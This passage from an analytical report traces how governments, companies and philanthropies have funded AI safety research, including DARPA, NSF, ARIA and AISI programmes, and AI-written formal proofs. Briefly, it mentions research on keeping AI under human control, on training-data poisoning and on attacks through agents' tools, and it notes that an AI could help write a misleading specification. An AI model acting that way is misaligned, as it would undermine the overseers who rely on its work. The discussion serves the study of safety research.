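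*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that average nearly 1.5 million lines per library, about seven times the length of the seL4 proof. But length is a poor measure of a proof's value. The seL4 team proved that its kernel does everything its specification requires, while Claude proved only that programs finish without crashing or making certain errors, so a library that returns wrong answers would still pass. The proofs also assume a simplified computer that runs one thread at a time, and Claude failed to prove some of its targets.

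In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees that AI has made verification mainstream but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. People still have to decide what to prove. Even so, the 123-library result makes proofs affordable for software that nobody would have paid experts to verify. The work refines an old method and could be a breakthrough if developers come to rely on it.

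Anthropic and Theorem carried out the project. Investors funded Theorem with $6 million, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*. Much of the project built on public research. It used the proof checker Rocq, which Inria, France's national computing institute, has developed since the 1980s. Nickolai Zeldovich, one of the project's researchers, had earlier helped build a verified file system at MIT with NSF money. But the fuzz tests came from a free testing service that Google runs.

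Private donors have paid for some of the work connecting AI to older proof tools. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit, funded a project that lets AI agents work with Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes using it to verify a new theorem in financial mathematics. Traytel knew little about the subject but, with a paid Claude subscription, completed a proof of more than 100,000 lines in three weeks.

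AI can also overtake a publicly funded project. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a multi-year project, with British government funding, to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced that Claude had finished one in 11 days. Claude probably benefited from the years mathematicians had spent working out how to express the ideas involved in a form computers can check, so the grant looks unnecessary only if the finished proof is all that matters.

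### Papers and funding by source

Counts of safety papers are hard to compare because they cover different organisations. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers from three companies over two and a half years. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covered five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 of their 9,439 generative AI papers, about one in eight, as safety and reliability research. Neither count shows what share of the whole field's safety papers came from universities, companies or non-profits, because both were limited to organisations chosen in advance and left out most non-profits.

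Even a complete count of papers by sector wouldn't show who paid. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper is a university paper, but some of the money came from Google. Eight of the robustness papers that appeared between 2017 and 2025 show how common such mixtures are. They are the seven already mentioned that name public funders, together with *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), on detecting adversarial inputs:

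| Source of money | Papers acknowledging it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Government | 8 |
| Company or industry consortium | 5 |
| Private foundation or other philanthropy | 3 |

These eight papers aren't a random sample, and robustness has received more military money than most safety topics. But they show that public money has funded safety research itself as well as the much earlier work it builds on.

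Funding totals are also incomplete, because companies rarely publish what they spend on safety staff and computing power. Philanthropies and governments usually announce their grants, and Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from these public sources. A chart based on grants alone would therefore exaggerate the share paid by governments and philanthropies, perhaps by a great deal. To publish a comparable figure, companies would have to decide what counts as safety spending. Preference training makes a chatbot both safer and more useful, so an accountant could reasonably include all of its cost or none of it.

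### Public foundations and private methods

The funding histories partly support the idea that public money pays for distant foundations while companies and philanthropies pay for recent safety methods:

| Method | Early foundation and funder | Later safety method and funder | First use in products or assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Reinforcement learning, 1977: US Air Force, then NSF | 2017: OpenAI and DeepMind | 2022 |
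| Adversarial training | Adversarial examples, 2013: Google | 2017: NSF, Google and Sloan | No clear date |
| Interpretability with sparse features | Sparse coding, 1996: US National Institute of Mental Health | 2023: Anthropic, and independent researchers with company support | 2025 |
| Debate | Interactive proofs, 1985: NSF and others | 2018: OpenAI | Still mainly experimental |
| Written principles | Reinforcement learning, as above | 2022: Anthropic | 2023 |
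| AI-written software proofs | Rocq, 1980s: Inria; seL4, 2009: mainly the Australian government | 2026: Anthropic and Theorem | Too early to tell |

The pattern is less informative than it looks. Large AI companies didn't exist in 1977, and governments paid for much of the basic research in computing, so most old research in the field probably had public money. Public grants also become easier to find further back, because every method builds on many earlier pieces of research. If a method built on ten of them, each with an independent 30% chance of public support, the chance that at least one had a public grant would be about 97%.

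Companies have also paid for foundational research. Google invented the transformer and discovered the adversarial examples that started the robustness field. Lean, the proof language that Claude used for Fermat's Last Theorem, began at Microsoft.

Governments have paid for methods close to practical use. HACMS went from launch to a successful test in about three years, and the Navy helped pay for a cheaper form of preference training that developers adopted soon after it appeared. Some projects were both public and private from the start. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes a verified cryptography library that Inria, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University developed together and whose code now runs in Firefox and Linux.

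The source of the money may therefore matter less than what the researchers needed. Barto and Sutton needed time and freedom, and a government was one of the few funders that would pay for an unfashionable idea. Kutasov and colleagues needed access to a company's models. The HACMS researchers needed a helicopter and a customer who cared more about security than cost. A grant programme can provide time and freedom, and sometimes a customer, but it can provide access to a frontier model only if a company cooperates.

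### What acknowledgements leave out

Tracing successful methods back to their funders gives a misleading picture of how often research succeeds. The history of reinforcement learning includes the Air Force's grant to Amherst, but not the other unusual theories that the Air Force paid people to investigate in the same years. It would read the same if 200 such projects had failed. Funders need to know the chance of a breakthrough per project, and this history can't provide it.

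Acknowledgements also don't prove that the money was necessary. Barto says the first project depended critically on public support, which is plausible, since no company had an obvious use for it. But he kept working on reinforcement learning when funders lost interest, by which time he had a university salary. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play draughts in this way in the 1950s, so someone else might have revived the idea later. The grants may have brought the field forward by several years rather than created it.

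Acknowledgements also don't usually show how much each funder gave or what the money bought. The paper by Tramèr and colleagues has four authors and lists seven sources of money: Swiss, German and American public funders, Google, and the philanthropy Open Philanthropy. One source might have paid a researcher's full salary while another paid for a few months of work. Acknowledgements often omit the salaries that universities and companies pay their own staff, which hides the public money that goes into universities and the private money behind company research.

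The long delays are equally hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning took decades to reach chatbots partly because computers were too slow and neural networks too small. Basic research funded today might be used much sooner, as AI-written proofs suggest, or an AI model might independently produce the same idea before the grant ends.

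## What United States programmes have funded and found

The records of whole programmes should include failed projects, which histories of successful methods leave out. DARPA ran three programmes before ChatGPT appeared: Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy, and GARD, which covered defences against deceptive inputs. NSF ran a competition on safety in 2023 and 2024, and the two agencies launched AI Forge in June 2026.

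DARPA's three programmes were part of a much larger effort. According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the agency invested more than $2 billion in AI from 2018 through its AI Next campaign, on topics ranging from statistical learning to explanation and assurance.

### Explainable AI

By the middle of the 2010s, neural networks could label photographs well, but even their designers could rarely say why a network had chosen one label over another. DARPA began planning a programme on this problem in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The programme aimed to help end users, such as an analyst deciding whether to act on a system's recommendation. DARPA wanted them to trust AI appropriately, relying on it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

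In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha divided the problem of explainable AI into three parts: building models that are easier to explain, designing good ways to present explanations, and understanding the psychology of effective explanations.

One of the teams gave an unusually frank account of its work in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). The team used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in a board while avoiding enemies. The agent usually finished most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The researchers wanted their software to explain each move by identifying what would have changed it. For example, an explanation might be that the agent turned west because of an enemy and would otherwise have gone straight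 on.

The software never produced sensible explanations. After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the agent was at fault. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to new places. The score collapsed every time, even though a game with no enemies should be easier. The agent had memorised good moves for common situations without learning a general rule, so there was no reasoning behind its moves for the software to explain.

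This finding was useful, though it was not what DARPA had funded the work to find. The agent had appeared to understand the game, and only deliberate changes to the game showed that it did not. Druce and colleagues then tested other learning algorithms in several games and found the same weakness in all of them. Training on more varied levels helped. After training on 10,000 variants of a game called CoinRun, a newer algorithm could cope with 90% of levels it had not seen before, compared with 80% for an older one. This replicated a result by CoinRun's creators.

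They also wanted to test MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans ahead, but had only enough computing power to run it on the simple task of balancing a pole. University researchers were already struggling to study the best AI systems when those systems played video games.

Even a reliable agent is hard to explain. If a car's vision system misses a pedestrian, a useful explanation might be that it would have seen someone in brighter clothes, but the system takes in pixels and has no input for clothing. Druce and colleagues therefore built a second model that predicted the agent's actions from things people can recognise, such as the number of enemies nearby. But many different changes would have led to a different action, and most are not worth mentioning. For example, flowers that died for lack of water would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen of England had. Only the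 first explanation is helpful, and nobody had a general way to make software choose it.

### Did the explanations help?

The team finished with a user study based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants commanded two groups of five marines defending a base, and could hand one group to an AI that played well in some situations and badly in others. An early version was too complicated for anyone to learn in the hour available, so the team simplified it. Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after seeing explanations of its past moves.

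With the explanations, participants got better at predicting when the AI would do well, and their scores improved. Druce and colleagues found no evidence that either improved significantly without explanations. The result is encouraging, but the team was testing its own software in a small game, and the participants were experienced StarCraft players. Some had wildly mistaken ideas about how the AI worked, which the team found hard to correct.

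Other teams ran similar studies. DARPA slides from 2021, published by the National Academies, list 12,700 participants across the programme, about 1,900 supervised. The first conclusion in the slides is that users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions. This is weak evidence of success, since people may like an explanation that makes them trust a wrong answer. The slides also describe a driving system that could take advice from people as written rules. The advice made the simulated or recorded driving safer and raised users' trust more than explanations alone did.

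DARPA deserves credit for testing explanations on people, because the rest of the field seldom did. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) state their finding in their title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Studies that did involve people often had discouraging results. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) cites research in which popular techniques proved ineffective or potentially risky, and argues that most explanation tools in use serve engineers and neglect the end users DARPA had in mind. This criticism applies to the whole field, including many techniques DARPA did not fund.

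### What became of the explanation methods

The programme ended about a year before ChatGPT came out, and many of its methods did not suit language models. A common way to explain a complicated model's decision is to build a simple model that imitates it on similar inputs. For a loan application, the simple model might show that income mattered most. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that such explanations become less reliable and less intuitive as models grow, because a language model spreads what it has learned over a huge number of internal values. The paper still describes them as valuable for auditing and debugging.

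A chatbot can also describe its own reasoning in words, but the description may not match what the model actually did, so it may not be the kind of explanation DARPA wanted. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer can also make the mistake harder to spot.

In 2018 David Bau and colleagues at MIT, funded partly by the Explainable AI programme, found groups of units in an image-generating network that corresponded to trees. When they switched those units off, the trees disappeared from the picture. In 2022 Bau and other researchers used similar interventions to find where a language model stored particular facts and to change those facts. Interpretability researchers still use experiments of this kind on language models. The programme therefore probably contributed to modern interpretability, but it is hard to say how much, because Bau had several funders and had begun this line of research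 earlier.

DARPA considers the problem unsolved. Its AI Forge guide, published five years after Explainable AI ended, says that many interpretability methods still show only which features were correlated with a decision, not what caused it. The guide also warns that automating explanations could produce convincing but untrue stories. Explainable AI produced new techniques and some good experiments on people, but no method that developers rely on to justify a frontier model.

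### Assured Autonomy and GARD

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2018, dealt with drones, vehicles and other machines that contain neural networks. Engineers normally certify an aircraft before it flies, but a network may encounter conditions that nobody tested. DARPA wanted to combine checks during design with monitoring during operation.

One test case was an experimental Boeing system that used a camera and a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft near the middle of the runway. Proving that the network gives the right answer for every small change to one image shows little about its safety over a whole journey, because each error affects what the camera sees next. In 2020 researchers at Stanford University combined image verification with a search for the most likely series of small disturbances that would steer the aircraft off course. The search found more likely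 failures than simpler methods did, but this kind of search cannot prove that a system has no faults.

Other teams, at Vanderbilt University and elsewhere, built programs that can prove limits on what a small neural network will make a machine do. Researchers have continued to improve these tools, mainly for vehicles, aircraft and robots. A frontier language model is vastly larger than these networks, and it is difficult to write down what it should never do, because a rule such as "do not deceive the user" lacks the precision of "stay within five metres of the centre line".

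GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) began funding teams around 2020. It supported the research on randomised smoothing described earlier, which proves that small changes to an image cannot alter the label. It also paid for shared testing tools, which may have been more useful. These give teams a common set of attacks, so a team can find out before publishing whether its defence will fail like the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

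GARD's teams built a testing platform called Armory and extended IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, both of which anyone can use. IBM had released the toolbox in 2018, so DARPA was paying to improve an existing tool. In 2024 DARPA began passing tools from the programme to the Pentagon's digital and AI office, a possible user.

The AI Forge guide says that attackers no longer limit themselves to subtle changes to data, but also manipulate the tools that AI agents use and adapt over many steps as the system responds. GARD's practice of testing defences against determined attackers remains useful for language models, but its proofs about pixel changes do not cover these attacks.

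### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems competition in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, with two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Together they planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5 million. Employees of the philanthropies could not take part in proposals, even unpaid.

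NSF wanted high confidence that a system was safe, but accepted that proving this for every possible input might be impossible. Researchers could instead systematically generate realistic but pessimistic test conditions. Every applicant had to say in plain English what "safe" meant for the whole system, list assumptions about its surroundings, and offer an at least partly automated way to check the claim. NSF returned larger proposals without review if they did not include plans for experiments on a real system.

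These rules made it hard for applicants to make vague promises, and also favoured systems whose safety is easy to define, such as the one in the runway example. NSF's list of dangers included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about, but an applicant who wanted to study it still needed a precise specification.

The announced projects reflect this. NSF named 11 projects worth $10.9 million, an average of about $1 million each. The total is close to what the call had set aside for one of its two years. Most of the projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning:

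- Researchers at Princeton University planned a supervisor that watches a self-driving car or home robot and steps in when necessary.
- A team at the University of Virginia planned to stress-test driving software with rare but realistic situations, then improve the software so that it does not fail in the same way again.
- Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, took on power systems that meet conditions unlike their training data.
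- A Harvard University team proposed theoretical guarantees that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour.

Only the Harvard project and one at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Illinois are clearly about generative AI. Applicants had to submit by May 2023, when few academics had worked on chatbots for more than a few months. Some grantees have since changed direction, which NSF does not forbid.

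The University of Wisconsin–Madison project, for example, was about recognising data unlike anything a model saw in training. Sharon Li's group there applied related ideas to false statements by chatbots, and in 2024 published HaloScope, a method for training a detector of false answers without anyone labelling answers as true or false. It examines a language model's internal activity while the model answers many questions, treats answers whose activity stands out in a particular way as probably false, and trains the detector on those guesses.

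The group tested HaloScope on questions chosen because many people answer them wrongly. HaloScope ranked a true answer from a small open model above a false one about 79% of the time, compared with about 81% for a detector trained on correct labels and 50% for guessing. Labels are expensive, so coming this close without them is an achievement. But a detector that is wrong about one pair in five cannot provide the high confidence NSF wanted.

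The UCLA and Illinois researchers helped extend a leading program for verifying neural networks. The program calculates a range that must contain the network's output. If the range is too wide to prove anything, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again on each. Earlier versions split problems well only for networks built from very simple operations. The 2024 extension also handles other operations, including some that transformers use, but it can still verify only networks that are tiny compared with those behind modern chatbots.

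The extension is clearly a refinement, while HaloScope is closer to a new method. Both also had other funders, so neither shows what NSF's money achieved by itself. As far as public documents show, developers do not use either to argue that a frontier model is safe. NSF's standard was that developers should be able to back up their safety claims with rigorous evidence, and the programme has not yet met it.

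NSF lists the call as archived, and its last deadline was in January 2024. Academics who want NSF money for safety research must now apply through more general competitions or AI Forge.

### AI Forge

AI Forge began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness to attack, in collaboration with NSF and CAISI. In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to agree on the problems. DARPA published 15 of these problems, five for each topic, and plans to revise the list every six months.

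The interpretability problems include finding out why an AI agent failed after a long series of steps, without access to its internal workings, and judging scientific results from systems with more knowledge than any human expert. The control problems involve making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human direction. For robustness, DARPA wants models that remain safe even if someone has hidden harmful examples in their training data, since nobody can check all the text a large model is trained on.

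The companies involved in the programme may well try solutions to problems they helped choose, whereas Explainable AI's methods had no developer waiting to use them. But the companies might also steer public money towards research that they would otherwise have paid for, and DARPA openly presents the programme to them as access to "the nation's top university talent". The programme's stated hypothesis is that early, shared research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and government. A method could speed up adoption by making people more willing to use AI, without making AI much safer.

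AI Forge also differs from a typical DARPA programme in how it selects projects. Universities send short abstracts to Riverside Research, a non-profit that administers the competition. A council chooses which teams present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. The evidence about DARPA's powerful individual managers is thin, and because a council makes the selections here, little of it applies to AI Forge.

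GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that runs the programme's website, gives the rules. They are very different from those of NSF's safety competition:

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge, first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to three or four years | 12 months |
| Largest award | $1.5 million | $1.5 million, plus computing power |
| Who could lead | US universities and non-profits | US universities and military academies |
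| Proposals per institution | No limit | One |
| First document | Full proposal with a 15-page project description | Five-page abstract |
| Research on attacks | Excluded | One of three main topics |

A team with the largest AI Forge award can spend $1.5 million in a year, four times the annual rate of the largest four-year NSF award. DARPA had earlier suggested that projects might receive $3 million or more. The computing power matters as much as the money because it comes with access to frontier models. Druce's team would have needed something equivalent in 2021. Teams must release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so any company can use them.

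Limiting each university to one abstract makes the competition cheap to run, but it leaves much of the selection to the universities. Someone at MIT or Berkeley has to choose among dozens of AI researchers before the council sees anything, and that person may know little about AI safety. A university with only one suitable researcher also gets one entry, so if the best ideas are concentrated in a few places, as they often are in research, the rule will exclude some of them. Team leaders must also be US citizens or permanent residents, which rules out many scientists working in the country on temporary visas.

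Nobody can judge the results yet. In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* showed that the first cycle had already closed to applications. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* set out a second cycle shortly before 23 October, when the next timetable was due. DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners from the first cycle.

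The second cycle has nine problems instead of 15 and adds a fourth topic, assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. Several of the new problems are broader than the old ones. The first list had separate entries for poisoned training data and for systems that keep learning after release, while the second has a more general problem on keeping AI secure and available when someone has compromised it. The Air Force's experience with small firms suggests that broader problems are an improvement, since firms did more with open topics than with narrow ones.

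### Whether one year is enough for theory

A year of funding is long enough to test an existing idea on a frontier model or make a promising technique more efficient, but it is much less suitable for theory. Richard Sutton's thesis on reinforcement learning came seven years after the Air Force first funded the project at Amherst. AI Forge team leaders have to commit only 20% of their time, about ten weeks a year, so most of the work falls to students and junior researchers. A doctoral student cannot plan a thesis around 12 months of funding.

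Theorists also need a stable problem. If DARPA revises its list every six months, a team that began with the first list could find its problem gone halfway through. Frequent revision makes sense for experiments on models that will soon be out of date, but a good definition or proof should outlast several generations of models. Finally, each team has to demonstrate its results to the council, and a theorist who has spent the year discovering that the obvious definition doesn't work has little to demonstrate, even if the discovery is important.

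A theorist who already knows what to prove might achieve a lot in a year, because AI can now write long proofs quickly. Traytel, for example, found that Claude helped to verify a theorem in three weeks. But AI Forge's theorists would first have to decide what it means for a model to be steerable or secure, and faster proofs help less with that. Universities can enter revised ideas in later cycles, but the programme could fund theory better by offering a few winners a second and third year without making them compete again. NSF's ordinary grants already last that long, but their future is uncertain.

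### The research budget

In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that federal research funding would fall in 2027, but also promised $5 billion for the use of AI in science, to come from NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Members of Congress asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up.

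Little of the $5 billion is likely to go to safety, because it supports the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the mission's first year, compared with NSF's 11 safety projects. Some of the Genesis projects may produce better ways to check AI-generated results, but that is not their main purpose.

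Safety was a small part of NSF's AI spending even before the cuts. The $10 million a year planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, part of which came from philanthropies, equals about 1.4% of the more than $700 million NSF spends on AI each year. The true share is higher because general grants also fund safety research, as Mądry's did at MIT. Calculating it precisely would require agreement on what counts as safety research.

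NSF's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" will make such counts harder. The agency now says it has funded super intelligence since the early 1960s, but researchers usually use that term for systems far more capable than people. Anyone who searches for NSF's AI grants by keyword will have to use both terms, and won't be able to tell from the label whether a project involves such systems.

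Rules proposed by the Office of Management and Budget would give political appointees the final say over which proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios defended the change by saying that too few grants aim at groundbreaking ideas. Boudreau and colleagues found some evidence that expert reviewers mark down very novel proposals, but this does not show that political appointees would choose better ones. An appointee could also reject every proposal on a topic they dislike, and safety researchers would have to consider that risk before starting a four-year project.

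## What programmes in Britain and elsewhere have funded and found

Britain's two largest AI safety programmes began with opposite funding strategies. ARIA's Safeguarded AI has £59 million to develop one ambitious approach, which a single director chose. AISI's Alignment Project invited ideas from almost any discipline and divided £27 million among 60 of them. Most of this work is unfinished, so for now we can learn more from how the two bodies spent the money, and how they changed their minds about it, than from the research findings.

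### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) sought a safety guarantee that covers every situation within stated limits, because testing covers only what testers try. A developer can ask a model thousands of questions and hire experts to provoke it, but users will still ask things that nobody tested. Even if a model gives safe answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

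The plan was to build what ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes as a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps other AI systems within agreed limits. One of Dalrymple's examples was balancing an electricity grid, for which the steps might look like this:

1. Engineers and AI models together write a mathematical model of the grid, including how demand varies, how quickly power stations respond and how often they break down.
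2. They write a safety specification. It might require that the chance of the grid's frequency ever leaving the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz stays below 0.1%.
3. Developers train an AI controller to run the grid, in a form that is easy to verify.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that this controller, acting in the modelled grid, meets the specification.
5. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the controller may act only if the proof passes.

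Such a proof doesn't have to list everything that could happen. One method gives every state of the modelled grid a danger score, V, which is never negative and is at least 1 in any state that the specification forbids. Suppose that, whatever state the grid is in, the controller never lets the expected score rise at the next step. Then

chance of ever reaching a forbidden state ≤ V(starting state)

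If the grid starts with a score of 0.0005, that chance is at most 0.05%, because a higher chance would raise the average future score above 0.0005. An AI may have to search for a long time to find a suitable V, but the checker only has to confirm that V meets the conditions. ARIA funds Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham to work on such certificates for specifications about the order and timing of events.

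The proof covers only what the model includes. If the model leaves out the possibility that one storm disables two power stations, for example, the proof doesn't cover that storm. Dalrymple therefore wanted people to audit the models, so the language for writing them has to be readable as well as exact.

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to disprove a common objection: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe AI could never compete with an ordinary one, and that businesses wouldn't use it even if it could compete. Dalrymple hoped the programme would produce at least one convincing demonstration in an industry where full use of the technology would be worth billions of pounds.

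Dalrymple also hoped success would change how governments and AI companies behave, and built a simple game-theoretic model of how this could happen. If the safe route is expected to take 30 years and offer only 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI, nobody has much reason to wait for it. A successful programme changes those expectations to 13 years and 6%, and rivals can then rationally agree to take the safe route together. The figures are guesses, but the model illustrates why Dalrymple thought a demonstration in a single industry could matter.

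### How ARIA changed course

The machine learning area, then called TA2, was supposed to train the controllers and produce the proofs. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to a single British non-profit. ARIA didn't let universities or for-profit companies host the work because it didn't expect them to have strong enough governance and security. Applicants could spend up to 40 of their 50 pages on questions about the organisation, and needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. They also had to forecast their results while allowing for general improvements in AI.

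ARIA ended the competition because of those general improvements. In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to produce now seemed likely to be developed without it, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably choose nobody. With the closing date near, a colleague suggested stopping immediately, and ARIA's chief executive agreed in a single call.

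ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that ARIA then dropped a planned second phase of the applications area, in which teams would have used safeguarded AI in physical systems, and let existing projects run to their scheduled end. The team on one of these projects, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

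ARIA's stated reason is that rapid progress had disproved an assumption of the programme, that the most dangerous AI might never become openly available. The original idea was to keep powerful AI inside a secure facility and release only narrower products with guarantees. But a gatekeeper controls only the AI systems whose owners use it, so it is little help against an attacker with their own powerful model.

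Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, judged that international agreement on gatekeepers was now less likely to come in time. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with software. ARIA also renumbered the technical areas, so "TA2" in a document from 2025 and "TA2" in one from late 2026 are different things:

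| Area | Original plan | Plan since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Languages and tools for writing models, specifications and proofs | The same, with wider scope and the £18 million from machine learning |
| TA2 | Machine learning, by one new non-profit | Applications, starting with cybersecurity |
| TA3 | Applications in physical systems | No longer exists under this name |

The new applications call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million. ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage today because they need only one flaw, while defenders must find them all. But an attack through a network works by driving a program into a state its designers didn't intend. If defenders can specify what the program may do and prove that it never does anything else, such an attacker has no flaw to exploit. ARIA's main evidence that this works in practice is the HACMS helicopter. The argument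 doesn't cover attackers who trick employees or tamper with a supplier's products, and ARIA cites estimates that purely technical attacks account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

ARIA plans to give three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify important software. The teams will work in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies its software for six weeks, then a separate group of hired attackers spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the team studies the attackers' report and agrees a new target with ARIA. A team that starts in September 2026 and finishes in November 2027 can complete about eight cycles, letting it choose harder targets as AI gets better at writing proofs.

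This is a sensible response to what went wrong before, and later events have already tested it. To show how good AI had become, ARIA cited a 2025 benchmark in which models wrote verified programs for 82% of tasks in one proof language but only 27% in another. Five months after the call came out, Anthropic and Theorem announced their proofs for 123 software libraries. ARIA had planned to start the first projects in September, but in December the programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, still said ARIA would name the winners "in the coming months".

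### Good steering, or a plan that aged too fast

There is a good case that ARIA steered the programme well. Before choosing a winner, it avoided committing £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to two years of work that the programme's own director had lost confidence in. NSF would find it hard to change direction so quickly because its awards last four years. Dalrymple's forecast also held up quite well, at least for proofs about software. Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, agrees that the specially trained models are no longer needed to use the programme's tools. However, Vilkinsons runs HASH and so depends on the programme for money.

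But better frontier models provide only part of what the £18 million was meant to fund. ARIA also wanted a secure, well-governed non-profit to pursue an alternative to ordinary AI development, and progress at AI companies doesn't create one. Proofs about software also don't show that anyone can guarantee how an AI will run a power grid, because that requires modelling the weather and the software team's work doesn't.

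Delay made the problem worse. Dalrymple published the first version of the plan in February 2024, and the machine learning team was due to start at the beginning of 2026. If ARIA had chosen a team in 2024, the team might have had a year of results before frontier models caught up, or it might have spent that year building something soon to be obsolete. Applicants also bore some of the cost of the change of mind. ARIA had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to develop their proposals, but any other applicants writing 50 pages and seeking £3.6 million did so at their own expense.

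On balance ARIA responded well, but to a problem that the plan had created. Under the abandoned part, a new team with £18 million would have worked on improving what frontier models could do, which much richer companies were already doing. The mathematical tools depend less on which model is best, and they had more funding after the change than before.

The change has made the programme less likely to produce the breakthrough that Dalrymple first had in mind. A program's code already describes what the program does, so verifying software avoids most of the first and hardest step of the original plan. Using AI to do it faster refines a method that is known to work, and may well protect more people sooner. The more ambitious question of whether anyone can give guarantees about a powerful AI acting in the physical world is now left mainly to the theorists.

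ARIA lists at least 18 theory projects, mostly at universities, and at least seven of the projects had closed by September 2026. Together, the projects are supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. Many of the teams use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. In April 2026 two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper on proving that the parts of a system are stable and then combining the proofs. This kind of work is hard to judge until someone builds something with it, and the programme ends in December 2027.

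Two uncertainties remain even if the tools work. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. A proof checker can't detect whether an AI has helped write a misleading specification, so people will have to audit specifications carefully. The tools may also make AI more capable. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on the programme's open-source problems and calls this a win-win, since better models will make the tools more useful. But the British public is paying for training material that some of the world's richest companies can use for free.

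### What the Alignment Project funded

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with about £15 million ($20 million), a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. Amazon's cloud business also offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI.

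AISI reports that about 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, but the 60 winning projects are in only eight countries. The best proposals may have come from countries with strong universities, or reviewers may have preferred institutions they knew. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000, enough to employ a few researchers for a year or two.

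Theory had an unusually large place in the call. AISI's list of research areas, reproduced in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, starts with information theory and cryptography, followed by computational complexity, economics, probability and learning theory. Interpretability and experiments on training come later. UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. That should have made the grants more likely to fund work that would not otherwise have happened, since newcomers to AI safety have fewer other funders.

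On UK AISI's website, two of the project's advisers praised its focus on provable guarantees. They were Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to invent interactive proofs, and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University.

AISI's announcement doesn't divide the winners into theory and experiment, but its three examples cover most of the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little drive to act in the world as possible.
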